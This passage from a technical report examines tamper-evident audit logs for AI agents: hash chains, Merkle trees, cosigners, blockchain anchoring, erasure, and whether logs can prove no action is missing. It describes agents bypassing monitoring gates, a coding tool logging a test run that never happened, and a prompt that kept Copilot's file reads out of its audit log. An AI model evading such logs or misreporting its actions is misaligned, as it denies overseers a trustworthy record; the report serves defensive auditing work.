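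The remedy is to give the latest hash to somebody outside the firm. If the firm sends 3a96 to its client that evening, the manager can still rebuild the chain, but it will end in 6cd0 instead of 3a96. The client's copy also exposes the deletion of record 4, because no record in the shortened chain has the hash 3a96. One hash protects every record up to that evening, but later records are unprotected until the firm sends a new hash.

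*PALA-1*, a draft format for audit records, lists three possible results for checking a log against a copy of its hash held outside the firm (Sparysh and Verteletskyi, 2026). If the copy equals the log's latest hash, the log is complete up to that point. If it equals an earlier hash, the records after that hash are unprotected, perhaps because the firm hasn't sent a newer copy. If it matches no hash in the log, somebody has replaced the log, rolled it back or cut it short.

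### Signatures and stolen keys

If the gate signs the hashes, an intruder who can edit the database but doesn't have the key can't rebuild the chain convincingly. But Sparysh and Verteletskyi report that signing a record on a workstation took 45 to 61 times as long as hashing its header. A gate can save most of the signing time by signing only the latest hash now and then, since that hash covers all the earlier records.

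A thief with the key can sign a rebuilt chain. Schneier and Kelsey limit the damage by changing the key after every entry. The logging machine shares a starting key, A_0, with a trusted machine elsewhere, and then works as follows:

```
Z_j     = MAC(A_j, Y_j)
A_{j+1} = H(A_j)
```

Y_j is the chain's hash at entry j, and MAC is a keyed hash. After computing the code Z_j and the next key, the machine destroys the current key, A_j. A thief who breaks in after entry 500 finds only the key for entry 501. Nobody can run the hash function backwards, so the thief can't work out any earlier key or use the stolen one to rewrite earlier entries. This property is called *forward integrity*. The trusted machine can compute every key from A_0 and check every entry.

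The thief would also struggle to hide a deletion. If the thief cut the log back to entry 300, continuing it would require key 301, which the machine destroyed long ago. A properly closed log also ends with a special entry, so a shortened log can't pass for a finished one. The trusted machine detects the damage only when the two machines next communicate, and the designer must decide how often they do.

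This scheme offers little protection against the firm itself, which could secretly keep a copy of A_0 and rewrite everything. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that the party keeping the log may be dishonest from the beginning. Its design relies on outsiders who regularly demand proof that the log still contains what it used to. With a hash chain, such a proof can require going through millions of entries.

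### Trees and short proofs

A *Merkle tree* makes the proofs short by hashing the records in pairs, then hashing pairs of those hashes, until only one hash is left, called the *root*. With eight records, it looks like this:

```
                      root
                /              \
          h1234                  h5678
         /     \                /     \
      h12       h34          h56       h78
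     /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
    h1   h2   h3   h4      h5   h6   h7   h8
```

Here h2 is the hash of record 2, h12 is the hash of h1 and h2 joined together, and so on. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) puts a 0 byte in front of each record and a 1 byte in front of each pair before hashing, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a record.

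An *inclusion proof* shows that a record is in the tree. For the email, record 2, the proof consists of the hashes h1, h34 and h5678. The client hashes the record to get h2, combines it with h1 to get h12, combines that with h34 to get h1234, and combines that with h5678 to get a root. If this matches the root the client already holds, the record is in the log unaltered. The client sees only hashes derived from the other seven records.

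A *consistency proof* shows that a newer log only adds to an older one. Suppose the client kept the root from when the log had six records, and the log now has eight. The firm supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The client combines h1234 with h56, which should give the old root. The client then combines h56 with h78, and h1234 with the result, which should give the new root. Both calculations use h1234 and h56, so the first six records must be the same in both logs. If the manager edited record 2 in the meantime, no set of hashes will pass both tests.

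Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. Crosby and Wallach report that, in a log of 80 million events, a hash chain might need 800 MB to prove that a randomly chosen event is present, whereas their tree needs 3 KB. The 800 MB is presumably one 20-byte hash for each of the 40 million events that, on average, follow the chosen one.

When a batch of records doesn't fill the tree, Bindschaedler and colleagues' system repeats the last record's hash. The records A, B, C then give the same root as A, B, C, C, so a reader can't tell from the root alone whether the agent made the last payment once or twice. Sparysh and Verteletskyi call repeating the hash a known mistake and move the unpaired hash up a level instead. A reader can probably catch a repeat in *Agent Flight Recorder*'s records, but only by checking the numbers in them.

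A tree still needs outsiders to check it. Anyone who controls the storage can rebuild the tree as easily as a chain, and the proofs help only if somebody has kept an old root and asks for them. Crosby and Wallach point out that if an operator knows that nobody will compare two particular roots, the operator can rewrite the records between them without being detected.

### Different histories for different readers

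Even if both the client and a regulator ask, the firm could keep two trees, one with the true record of the email for the regulator and one with the three-attachment version for the client. Each would receive valid inclusion and consistency proofs, because their proofs and the roots they check them against would come from the same tree. This is called a *split view* or equivocation.

Certificate Transparency, the best-known system of public logs, covers the certificates that browsers use to check that they have reached the real website. The companies that issue certificates submit them to public logs, and website owners search the logs for certificates they never ordered. A log returns a signed timestamp for each submission, and anyone who has seen the timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof, which shows that the certificate is in the log. If the log can't provide one, that is evidence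 against its operator. But Laurie and colleagues concede that a log can show inconsistent views to different clients. They conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party, and they leave the remedy to other work.

Copying this system for agents raises two further difficulties. The log may issue its signed timestamp before it adds the entry, so a gate that sends an email once it has the timestamp is relying on a promise that the entry will be added. Certificate Transparency also depends on website owners knowing which certificates they ordered. The people on the payroll list don't know what to look for, so somebody else would have to check the log for them.

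Readers can detect split views by comparing the roots they have received. Crosby and Wallach require clients to pass each root to auditors immediately. But the accounting firm's client and its regulator have no routine reason to compare theirs.

Cosigners compare the log's roots on behalf of readers. Each cosigner stores the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Readers reject any root that too few cosigners have signed. If there are n cosigners and each root needs t signatures, two conflicting roots need 2t signatures, so at least 2t − n cosigners must have signed both. With five cosigners and a threshold of three, a single dishonest cosigner may be enough for a split view. With a threshold of four, three would have to cheat, but the log can't publish new roots while two cosigners are offline. Cosigners don't check whether the records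 are true, so they will also sign roots that cover false records.

The SCITT architecture extends the idea of Certificate Transparency to signed statements about any product. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes a ledger service, or *transparency service*, that checks each statement against its own registration policy before registering it and issues receipts that anyone can verify offline. The statement itself may be encrypted. Receipts must support inclusion proofs, but support for consistency proofs is optional. A receipt for the email's record would therefore show that the service had registered it, but wouldn't by itself rule out a second history. Each service chooses how to prevent that, whether by special hardware, agreement among several machines or cryptographic proofs.

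When the firm registers its records matters as much as where. *COGITATOR Witness Protocol* (G, 2026) proposes a single root for everything an agent did in one run, including calls that a policy blocked, and recommends registering it with a SCITT service after the run ends. If the run lasts eight hours, the operator has eight hours to alter the early records.

### Anchoring in a blockchain

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, so in principle no single operator can rewrite it. Bindschaedler and colleagues use one as the outside party. Their recorder collects agent records into batches, builds a Merkle tree for each batch, and publishes a root that also covers the previous one:

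```
R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1})
```

M_t is the Merkle root of batch t. Only R_t and a pointer to its predecessor go on the blockchain. In the tests, this layer detected all ten forked logs, none of which the chain or the Merkle tree had detected.

The cost depends mostly on the size of the batches. The researchers published 100 roots on a test network and measured how much computation each one required. They then estimated the price on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and on a cheaper network built on top of it (a "layer 2"). The figures below are for 100,000 records arriving at one per second.

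| Records per batch | Longest wait for protection | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The amounts of computation are measurements, but the dollar figures depend on assumed values for fees and the price of Ethereum's currency, both of which fluctuate. Recording itself takes about 48 microseconds for a typical record.

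Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a blockchain only for parties who haven't agreed on a neutral third party in advance. The accounting firm and its client could instead name a timestamping service in their contract, which may well be cheaper. Even with a blockchain, a reader has to know which address belongs to the firm's recorder, and the firm announces that address itself. A dishonest firm could publish two histories from two addresses and later announce the address whose history suited it better. To prevent this, the client should get the address before any dispute begins. The client will also need the record and its proof from the firm, because the blockchain holds neither.

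### Stolen keys and false dates

A thief who copies the gate's signing key on Friday can use it to forge an approval dated the previous Tuesday. The signature will be valid, but an outside log records its own time when the entry arrives, in this case Friday. The three-day gap doesn't prove forgery, since the gate may have been offline, but it gives an investigator a reason to ask about the delay. A firm that sets a maximum delay for registering records can reject any that arrive after it.

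Sello's revocation rule also relies on the log's time, but Figuera admits that forgeries logged between the theft and the official revocation time still pass. Moving the revocation time back would catch them but also reject the genuine receipts from the same period.

The log's timestamp shows only that a record existed by then. The firm can also show that the record wasn't written before a given time by copying the log's signed receipts into its own chain, as Sparysh and Verteletskyi do. Nobody could have predicted the signature on a receipt issued at 14:00, so the firm must have written every record that follows it in the chain after that time. If the log registers the chain's next hash at 14:05, the firm wrote the records between that receipt and that hash in those five minutes. This still depends on the outside log having an accurate clock and a secure signing key.

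### When no outside party is reachable

Some machines can't send anything out, such as a robot working underground or a computer in a workplace that forbids outgoing data. Sparysh and Verteletskyi designed PALA-1 for such cases. It uses a plain hash chain, which a reader can check without a key and without seeing the records' contents.

The check has three parts, and a program must report the result of each separately. The program can check internal consistency using only the log. To check completeness, it needs a copy of the latest hash from outside the log, and without one it must report "not checked" instead of a pass. Showing that the history existed at a given time requires an outside party.

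Without that party, the owner can discard the whole log, start a new chain and present the robot as new. A security chip can sign the chain to show which robot it came from, but it would sign the replacement too. A hardware counter that never returns to zero is better, because a new chain on a robot with a high count looks suspicious. When the robot regains contact, it can publish its latest hash. Any later change to the history before that hash can then be detected, but the owner may have written all of that history shortly before the hash was published.

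The format orders records by sequence number rather than by the robot's own clock, because a device without a battery-backed clock starts at 1 January 1970 each time it boots. The format also labels each clock time with how reliable it is.

Older ideas from Schneier and Kelsey would help here. They suggest sending the log's opening messages by courier, or reading a shortened hash of about 20 digits over the phone. They also let machines store each other's latest hashes. Two robots that meet in a tunnel could exchange hashes without a network, and the owner of one log would then have to alter the other too to hide a rewrite. The exchange offers little protection if the same person owns both robots.

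### Permanent records and erasure

The better these methods work, the harder it becomes to remove anything. European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased, and a record of the email may name the employee, the lawyer and the client. But deleting that record from the chain would look the same as tampering.

The usual approach is to keep only hashes in the permanent log and store the contents elsewhere. The firm can then delete the contents, and the chain can still be verified. But people can still use a hash to test guesses about short contents, such as an email address.

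Designers can solve this by encrypting a record's contents first and hashing the encrypted version, as PALA-1 does. To erase a record, the operator destroys its key, which leaves unreadable data and a hash that nobody can test guesses against. A checking program then reports that the record exists but its contents are unreadable. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, the log keeps a hash of the unencrypted contents, so guessing still works after the key is destroyed.

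Erasure is also only as precise as the keys, so a firm that uses one key per day can't erase one person's data without losing everyone else's from that day. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each record its own key, but compute it from a key for the whole batch. They point out that deleting a record's key achieves nothing while the batch key exists. Their system computes each batch key from a master secret, so a firm that keeps the master secret can recreate every key it claims to have destroyed.

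Neither design is presented as satisfying the law. The unencrypted parts of a record, such as the time and the name of the tool, may still identify a person. Erasure can also destroy evidence that somebody else needs, and a dishonest firm might use erasure requests as an excuse to destroy it. PALA-1 adds a permanent entry whenever an operator destroys a key, so a reviewer can see that the key was destroyed but not whether anyone had requested it.

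Crosby and Wallach offer a stricter method for routine deletion, in which each hash in the tree also covers a summary of the records below it. If the summary is the latest "keep until" date among those records, the firm can delete the whole branch once that date has passed and use the remaining hashes to prove that every deleted record had expired. Somebody still has to check that the firm entered the right dates.

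## What would justify saying that no action is missing?

Hash chains, trees and cosigners protect records that somebody wrote. As Theodoro points out, an entry that was never written leaves no gap in a chain. If the accounting firm's agent sent another email at 14:20 and nothing recorded it, the chain would still verify, the cosigners would still sign the log's root, and the client's copy of the latest hash would still match.

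To rule out such an email, the firm needs *coverage*, meaning a record of every boundary-relevant action in a stated scope. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* cites ISA 315, a financial auditing standard that distinguishes occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (every event has a record). An auditor can test occurrence by picking entries from the books and checking them. To test completeness, the auditor has to start with a source outside the books, such as a supplier's own list of invoices, and check that each item appears in the books.

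### The argument from a single way out

Romanchuk and Bondar argue for coverage from the way a system is built. Their law P-1a, *non-bypass*, reads:

```
ExternalEffect(act, s, s′) ⇒ ThroughMembrane(act, s, s′)
```

`ThroughMembrane` is true if the action left by the gate's route, the gate made a decision about it, and a record binds that decision to the action. P-1a implies coverage only because this definition already includes the record. The operator of a real system still has to show that no action can take effect except through the gate, and that the gate never lets one through without recording it.

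Shaw's crash tests are good evidence that one gate keeps its records, but they don't show that agents always use the gate. Shaw's checker compared the stored records with the requests that clients sent, so an action for which nobody asked permission would be missing from both. Overload can also leave actions out of the gate's records. Each worker process of Shaw's gate accepts at most 64 requests at once, and it rejects any further request with an error and doesn't record it. If the client then fails open, the action runs and the only trace is the client's own note.

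Romanchuk and Bondar list six *scope conditions* for their claims. For the accounting firm, they would mean roughly this:

| Condition | What the firm would have to show |
|---|---|
| SC1, channels | Its list of routes to the outside is complete |
| SC2, no bypass | Every route on the list forces actions through the gate |
| SC3, control | It can set policy for, stop, and guarantee records of everything it counts as inside |
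| SC4, records | The records are complete, and nobody can delete, roll back or fork them undetected |
| SC5, settings | It has declared the horizon and other settings that define a policy expansion |
| SC6, accounting | Every change outside also appears in the data from which it counts its actions |

SC6 is easy to overlook. If the firm counts sent emails using its mail tool's replies, it will miss any message that was sent even though the tool reported an error.

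SC4 can't serve as a premise here, because it requires complete records and completeness is what the firm is trying to prove. The firm could independently establish only the second half of SC4, about deletion and forks. The claim that no action is missing depends mostly on SC1 and SC2, and one exception to either defeats it. Romanchuk and Bondar call a path around the gate a violation of the model's assumptions, "not a recoverable implementation flaw".

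One way to test SC2 is to list every path and check each one. *Governed MCP*, which puts a gate inside an operating system's kernel, first claimed that all 123 paths went through a check. A rebuilt test then enumerated every synchronous path by which an agent could reach the system. It found 59, of which 43 went through a check, and the paper withdrew its earlier claim. Complete mediation still holds for two groups of paths, including calls to tools, but six direct routes into the kernel remain open until a later release. The total number of paths also changed between the two counts, so the reliability of a claim that "all paths" are covered depends on the method used to find them.

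The alternative is to block every way the agent can act except one. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that can delete messages from a mailbox directly while an approved tool is reading it. Checking the tool's calls achieves little there. Mediation is complete only if the agent has no other way to act, so the design isolates the agent instead of trying to predict what it might do.

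The position of the gate matters for the same reason. *Kairos* (2026) places its monitor on the host machine, where all input and output has to pass, because a monitor that handles tool calls detects only the actions an agent declares. Suppose the accounting firm's gate checks the `send_email` tool, but the agent can also run scripts. A script could connect directly to a mail server, bypassing the gate. A monitor at the edge of the machine would detect connections made by either route.

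The firm can more easily show that a machine has only one way out than that a list of tools is complete, and an engineer can test this by trying to get out another way. Limiting the machine to one exit doesn't help with agents elsewhere, such as one that an employee starts on a laptop with a personal login.

### Two histories with identical records

The firm's client may not want to rely on the firm's description of its own architecture. Suppose the client's auditor receives only the agent's log, and the firm claims that every email the agent sent had a person's approval. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that no way of reading this log can justify accepting the claim. The proof has four premises:

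1. The agent and the team that runs it write their own records. They may leave out an action, but they never record one that didn't happen.
2. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the agent's team can't alter those records.
3. A *sound* rule never returns SUPPORTED when the claim is false and never returns CONTRADICTED when it is true. It may return UNDECIDABLE.
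4. Whatever happened, the agent could also have taken one more action that broke the policy, without changing any independent record that the auditor reads.

In one history, the agent sends two emails, both with approval, and logs both. In another, it sends the same two emails and also sends the payroll list to a stranger without approval. It leaves this third email out of its log.

The auditor reads the same log in both histories, so a fixed rule gives the same verdict in both. SUPPORTED would be wrong in the second history and CONTRADICTED in the first, so a sound rule has to return UNDECIDABLE.

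The general proof (Corollary 1 in the paper) works the same way. Suppose a rule returns SUPPORTED for some history. If the claim is false in that history, the rule is unsound. If the claim is true, then by premise 4 there is a second history with the same records and one hidden violation. Because the records are the same, the rule also returns SUPPORTED for the second history, where the claim is false. So a sound rule never returns SUPPORTED.

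How much this proves depends on the premises. The assumption in premise 1 that nobody invents entries is generous to the log, since Dai and colleagues made a coding tool log a test run that never took place. But dropping that assumption wouldn't help the log show that no action is missing, because more histories would then fit the same records.

Premise 3 sets a very high standard. An ordinary financial auditor checks samples and accepts a small risk of error, and the paper acknowledges that its verdicts are not assurance opinions of that kind. The proof shows that an auditor can't be certain from the agent's log that no action is missing, but the auditor might still have good reason to think the log is probably complete. Statistical methods can also estimate how many actions the logs missed, if their own conditions are met.

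The argument depends mainly on premise 4, which is the premise a firm can make false. If every external email has to pass through a gateway that the agent's team doesn't control, a third email would add a line to the gateway's log, and the two histories would leave different records. This is Romanchuk and Bondar's non-bypass condition, with the added requirement that someone outside the agent's team keeps the gateway's records. An independent record of effects, such as a bank's list of payments, could serve the same purpose.

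The same reasoning applies to a plain claim that the log is complete. Any action missing from the log would make that claim false, even if the action broke no policy.

### Why hashes and signatures don't help

By Corollary 3, a firm can't show that no action is missing from its log by pointing to signatures, a hash chain and a copy of the latest hash held by an outside party. The omitted email never became an entry, so no hash covers it and nobody had to sign it. The log's entries, signatures and outside hash are therefore the same in both histories, and they all verify.

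Sending hashes outside the firm narrows its opportunity to hide an action. If the firm sends one to its client every minute, it can't wait for the lawyer's complaint and then delete the 14:02 entry. It would have to leave the email out from the start, which is still easy for software that never logs a certain kind of action.

Numbering the entries has a similar limit. A gap in the numbers shows that an entry was lost, but an action that bypasses the gateway never gets a number, so it leaves no gap.

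### One exception is enough

Refuting a claim takes much less evidence than proving it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* requires an auditor to specify four things before reading any records: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who wrote them, and the rule for deciding. A firm's statement that a person approves every external email then becomes the narrower claim that every email with an attachment its agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. This leaves out emails without attachments, but an auditor can test it.

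The rule has three possible results:

| Verdict | When the auditor may return it |
|---|---|
| SUPPORTED | Independent evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope, and each action met the policy |
| CONTRADICTED | The records establish that at least one action in scope broke the policy |
| UNDECIDABLE | Anything else; the auditor names the record that would have settled the question |

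The email to the press address, tx-23, went out without the grant that P-7 requires, so it alone contradicts the March claim. If the authorisation server's log is complete, further records can't change that, however many approved emails they contain.

The entry for tx-23 in the agent's log proves that the agent sent the email only if we assume that nobody invents entries. Without that assumption, a person might have used the account to send it. False entries seem unlikely, because a team has little reason to invent evidence against itself.

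Even if tx-23 had never happened, the March claim wouldn't be SUPPORTED until the auditor had matched every delivery in the gateway's log to a grant. A description of the system's settings can't replace this matching. The agent's configuration includes an approval step, but it doesn't show what the agent sent in March.

The gateway logged the fourth email, but the agent's log omits it. The authorisation server has no grant for it, but the gateway can't show whether the agent or a person sent it. The paper therefore leaves it UNDECIDABLE until another record identifies the sender.

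The result would be different for a claim with a different scope. Applying the paper's rules to three possible claims gives:

| Claim about external emails with attachments in March | Effect of the fourth email |
|---|---|
| The agent's log lists every one sent from the agent's account | CONTRADICTED, whoever sent it |
| The agent's log lists every one that the agent sent | UNDECIDABLE until somebody identifies the sender |
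| Every one that the agent sent met P-7 | UNDECIDABLE on this email alone, though tx-23 contradicts the claim anyway |

A firm that wants a testable claim should therefore make that claim about the account rather than the agent, since the gateway can observe the account. The firm would also then have a reason to stop people from sharing the account.

These rules can favor a firm that loses its records, which gets UNDECIDABLE, over one that keeps them, which may get CONTRADICTED. As a partial remedy, the auditor should report a lost log as a failure in its own right. The paper leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record is missing, and whether silence should ever count as a violation. It would be fairer to the people on the payroll list if the firm bore that uncertainty, since only the firm could have kept the record.

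### Which records were due?

Comparing two logs works well when every action should leave one line in each log. But many actions pass through several stages, and a missing record isn't always a fault. If the gate rejects an email, there should be no delivery record. An auditor therefore needs to know which records ought to exist.

Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution*, derive the answer from rules that the parties fix in advance. Every assessment has a scope with eight parts:

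```
S = ⟨I, C, A, B, H, P, W, t_c⟩
```

I is the intended action, C the exact request, and A the particular attempt. B is the set of components covered, and H the last stage covered. P, the *profile*, lists the records each stage requires. W is the verifier, a named party whose available evidence counts, and t_c is the cutoff time.

Each requirement in the profile is a *record obligation*, with a trigger, a deadline, a list of acceptable sources and a description of what the record must contain. Once the trigger occurs, the record is due whether or not anybody writes it. The verifier must receive the record by the deadline, so storing it on the firm's server isn't enough.

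Their main example, Case B, concerns a request to an outside identity service to disable an account that software uses to log in to a company's systems. Times are in arbitrary units.

| Record | Trigger occurs | Due | Verifier receives it | At cutoff 31 | At cutoff 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended action | 0 | 2 | 1 | Covered | Covered |
| Exact request | 1 | 3 | 2 | Covered | Covered |
| Decision to allow it | 4 | 5 | 5 | Covered | Covered |
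| Local commitment to send it | 6 | 8 | 7 | Covered | Covered |
| Request sent to the service | 7 | 9 | 8 | Covered | Covered |
| Status report | 7 | 15 | 12 | Covered | Covered |
| Final result | 7 | 30 | 40 | Missing | Covered |

The status report arrives on time but reads OUTCOME_UNKNOWN. That is acceptable, because a status report only has to record what the reporter knew at the time. It can't replace the final result, which has to come from the identity service.

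The final result is due at time 30. The verifier still doesn't have it at 31, so the assessment is INCOMPLETE. The record arrives at 40, and a new assessment at 41 returns COMPLETE_WITHIN_SCOPE. The earlier assessment remains correct for its cutoff, and the missed deadline stays in the report. The late record shows that the service observed at 24 that the account was disabled and wrote the record at 25, but the deadline was still missed because the verifier hadn't received the record by 30. The action had succeeded well before the first assessment, which was INCOMPLETE because the verifier lacked the evidence.

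Under the same rules, the gate's UNKNOWN entry after the 14:02 crash at the accounting firm could count as a status report, but a record of whether the email arrived would still be due.

Wu and colleagues apply the three results in this order:

1. INCOMPLETE, if at least one record was due and the verifier has established that it has no acceptable copy.
2. COMPLETE_WITHIN_SCOPE, if the list of due records is itself complete and the verifier has an acceptable record for each.
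3. UNKNOWN, if the evidence supports neither.

INCOMPLETE comes first because one proven gap is enough, even if other questions remain open. But a search that finds nothing proves a gap only if the verifier knows that the search covered every place where an acceptable record could be. In Case B, Wu and colleagues stipulate that the verifier keeps everything it receives and searches all of it. Without that stipulation, the result at 31 would have been UNKNOWN.

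The profile also covers refusals. If the gate had refused the request, four records would have been enough: the intended action, the exact request, the decision and the final refusal. But the verifier must not infer a refusal from missing later records. Otherwise a firm could hide an action by recording nothing after the decision and claiming the gate had refused the request.

Case C shows a limit of the method. One intended action may lead to several attempts. Suppose the verifier has every due record for the first attempt but no complete list of attempts. The first attempt is COMPLETE_WITHIN_SCOPE, but the claim about all attempts is UNKNOWN. An unlisted attempt creates obligations that nobody knows about, so the problem of the two histories recurs at the level of attempts. The method replaces a vague question about missing records with a precise one about missing triggers, but Wu and colleagues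 acknowledge that it can't discover hidden triggers. Their cases are constructed, and they haven't tested the method on a working system.

### Receipts that nobody wrote or nobody returned

The agent's team can't write or alter receipts from outside services, so these receipts seem to meet the requirement in the impossibility proof. However, they have two gaps.

In the more basic attack, which Figuera calls the *suppression attack*, an agent calls only services that don't issue receipts. The owner then sees an empty log, just as they would if the agent had done nothing. No service issues these receipts yet, so every agent's log is empty, whatever the agent does.

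Figuera sketches a remedy but hasn't built it. The agent's authorisation token would name a few services as an "anchor set", and each of these services would issue a *heartbeat* receipt every few seconds, even if the agent hadn't called it. Missing heartbeats would be evidence that somebody was blocking receipts. The operator could block the heartbeats too, so Figuera suggests sending some of them directly to the owner.

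Heartbeats would help against an operator who cuts the connection between the services and the log. They would do little about an agent that sends the payroll list through some other service, because the heartbeats from the anchor set would continue. Only restricting where the agent can connect would address that, which again requires a gate the agent cannot bypass.

The other gap is that a search may not return every matching receipt in the log. Suppose the owner asks for every receipt with a certain token's hash, and the log returns ten, each with a valid inclusion proof. Each proof shows only that its receipt is in the log, so the log could hold twenty such receipts. In Wu and colleagues' terms, the owner knows what the search returned but not whether it covered everything.

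A search can miss receipts even if no one is dishonest. The log's operator may leave out receipts deliberately or by mistake, and the search index may lack entries that the log contains. Rekor, the existing public log that Figuera's protocol uses, doesn't index the field that holds the token's hash, so it may need extra software to search for a token's receipts. The owner may also search one log when some of the receipts are in another.

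Figuera describes three remedies:

- **A signed answer.** The log signs a statement that these are all the matching receipts as of a certain log size. The signature doesn't make the statement true, but an owner who later finds an eleventh receipt from before that point can prove that the answer was false.
- **A full scan.** The owner downloads the whole log and searches it. This defeats omissions by the operator, and it works because the token's hash isn't encrypted. At 467 bytes each, 100 million receipts would take up about 47 GB.
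- **Several logs.** The service submits each receipt to independent logs, and the owner queries all of them. Hiding a receipt would then require every one of those logs to cooperate.

If cosigners have checked the log's root, the full scan gives the strongest assurance because the owner no longer depends on anyone's answer to a query. It would be expensive for one accounting firm, but an auditor could do it for many clients at once. Figuera's current software offers none of the three, and its documentation describes its search as a way to discover receipts, not to prove that none is missing.

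### The Copilot audit log

In August 2025, the security-training company Pistachio reported a gap in the audit log of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. When a user asks Copilot to summarise a file, the log normally shows that Copilot opened the file for that user. According to Pistachio's report, *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, a user could keep this entry out of the log by asking Copilot not to include a link to the file. Zack Korman, who wrote the report, found the problem by accident on 4 July while trying to produce log entries for a product test.

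Accounts differ slightly on what was missing. Pistachio describes the log as empty, while heise online's *AI assistant* describes an empty log entry. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) specifies that the log had an entry for the conversation but that the entry didn't name the file. Its author repeated the request after Microsoft's fix and found the file listed.

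Whether this was a failure of coverage depends on what the log was supposed to list. Nian and colleagues distinguish the share of actions that appear in a log from the share of necessary details recorded for each action. Copilot's log was complete but poor in detail if it was supposed to list conversations, but it was missing an action if it was supposed to list each file read. The second reading better fits Microsoft's current documentation, in which the company promises references to all the files, emails and other resources that Copilot accessed for a request.

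The file count is also the one that matters to an investigator, who would search for the payroll list by name to learn who had read it and find nothing. By design, the log doesn't also list Copilot's reads as ordinary file accesses by the user, so there was no second entry to compare. An entry that listed no file might look the same whether Copilot had read the payroll list or answered without opening anything.

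Microsoft rated the problem "important" and scheduled the full fix for 17 August. Pistachio reports that the company said on 14 August that it had no plans to tell customers. Heise online notes that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had described the problem at a security conference in August 2024, so customers may have a year or more of entries with missing file names. None of the three accounts identifies anyone who used the gap to hide a theft, but the affected logs would be poor evidence that nobody did.

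### The list behind the claim

Korman could show that the log was wrong because Korman had an expectation to test it against. Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, used a published list in the same way. The documentation for Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, lists the administrative actions that the tool logs. Knowles created an agent, carried out actions from the list, waited 24 hours and looked for the entries.

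Four types of action had left no record: removing an agent's login requirement, changing the settings for logging its conversations, sharing it with other users, and publishing a new version. Somebody could therefore have opened an agent to anonymous users and switched off the logging of what they asked, without leaving a record of either change.

Microsoft fixed all four by October 2025. In November, Knowles found that two of them were again producing entries only sometimes or not at all, and Microsoft's engineers couldn't reproduce the fault. The result of a coverage test can therefore go out of date within weeks, so an operator needs to repeat the test after software changes.

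Knowles had also reported a fifth event. Microsoft replied that this one was logging as intended and updated the documentation. That may well have been the right correction, but it removed the discrepancy without changing what the log recorded.

Every argument for coverage depends on such a list. For Romanchuk and Bondar, it is the list of channels. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* concedes that even comparing a log with an independent record can't show that the log contains every external action, because an action could have bypassed every recorded path. Wu and colleagues concede that a profile can leave out a useful stage and still be completely covered by its own standard. If the accounting firm's profile covers email but not calendar invitations, the agent could paste the salaries into an invitation and the result would still correctly be COMPLETE_WITHIN_SCOPE. A client who receives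 that result also needs to see the profile and judge whether it includes the actions that could have harmed them.

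## Can unrecorded actions be counted?

Even if the accounting firm can't prove that every email has a record, it may be able to estimate how many records are missing. Statisticians call the method *capture-recapture* because biologists use it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch carries marks, the first catch was probably about half the fish in the lake. The same reasoning works for lists of people. The U.S. Census Bureau's *The Post-Enumeration Survey* (2021) explains how the bureau interviews a sample of people independently of the census and matches the two lists to estimate how many people the census missed.

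### Two incomplete logs

Suppose the firm has two logs of the emails its document agent sent in a month, one from the agent's software and one from the mail gateway. The agent's log lists 80 emails, the gateway's lists 60, and 48 appear in both. Together they list 92 different emails (80 + 60 − 48).

The agent's log contains 48 of the gateway's 60 emails, or 80%. If it also caught 80% of all the emails, then its 80 entries are 80% of the total, and the total is 100:

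```
N = 80 × 60 / 48 = 100
```

About eight emails are therefore in neither log. The same figure comes from multiplying the 32 emails found only in the agent's log by the 12 found only in the gateway's and dividing by the 48 found in both.

The estimate is imprecise if the lists share few entries. Vuillermoz, Aouba and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010*, compared 754 deaths from an association's register with 241 from death certificates and found only 27 on both lists. The formula gives 6,730 deaths, with a 95% interval of 4,381 to 9,079. (A method for computing 95% intervals should produce ranges that contain the true number 95% of the time.) Three more matches would have lowered the estimate by about 670.

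### When both logs lose the same actions

The formula assumes that the two logs miss emails independently. Suppose instead that both send their entries over the same network connection, which sometimes fails. The agent still sent 100 emails and the logs still hold 80 and 60, but now 54 emails are in both.

| | Logs fail separately | Logs fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Emails in both logs | 48 | 54 |
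| Different emails seen | 92 | 86 |
| Emails actually missing | 8 | 14 |
| Estimated total | 100 | About 89 |
| Estimated missing | 8 | About 3 |

More emails are missing in the second case, but the estimate is lower. An auditor can't detect the error from the figures 80, 60 and 54, because two independent logs would produce much the same figures if there were 89 emails in total.

Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, show that every estimate of this kind needs an assumption that the data can't test. Two models can fit the same lists equally well and give totals arbitrarily far apart. They conclude that an analyst who can't justify the assumption from knowledge of the data shouldn't produce an estimate. A third log lets the auditor check whether two of the logs tend to miss the same actions, but the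 auditor still has to assume something about the actions that all three missed.

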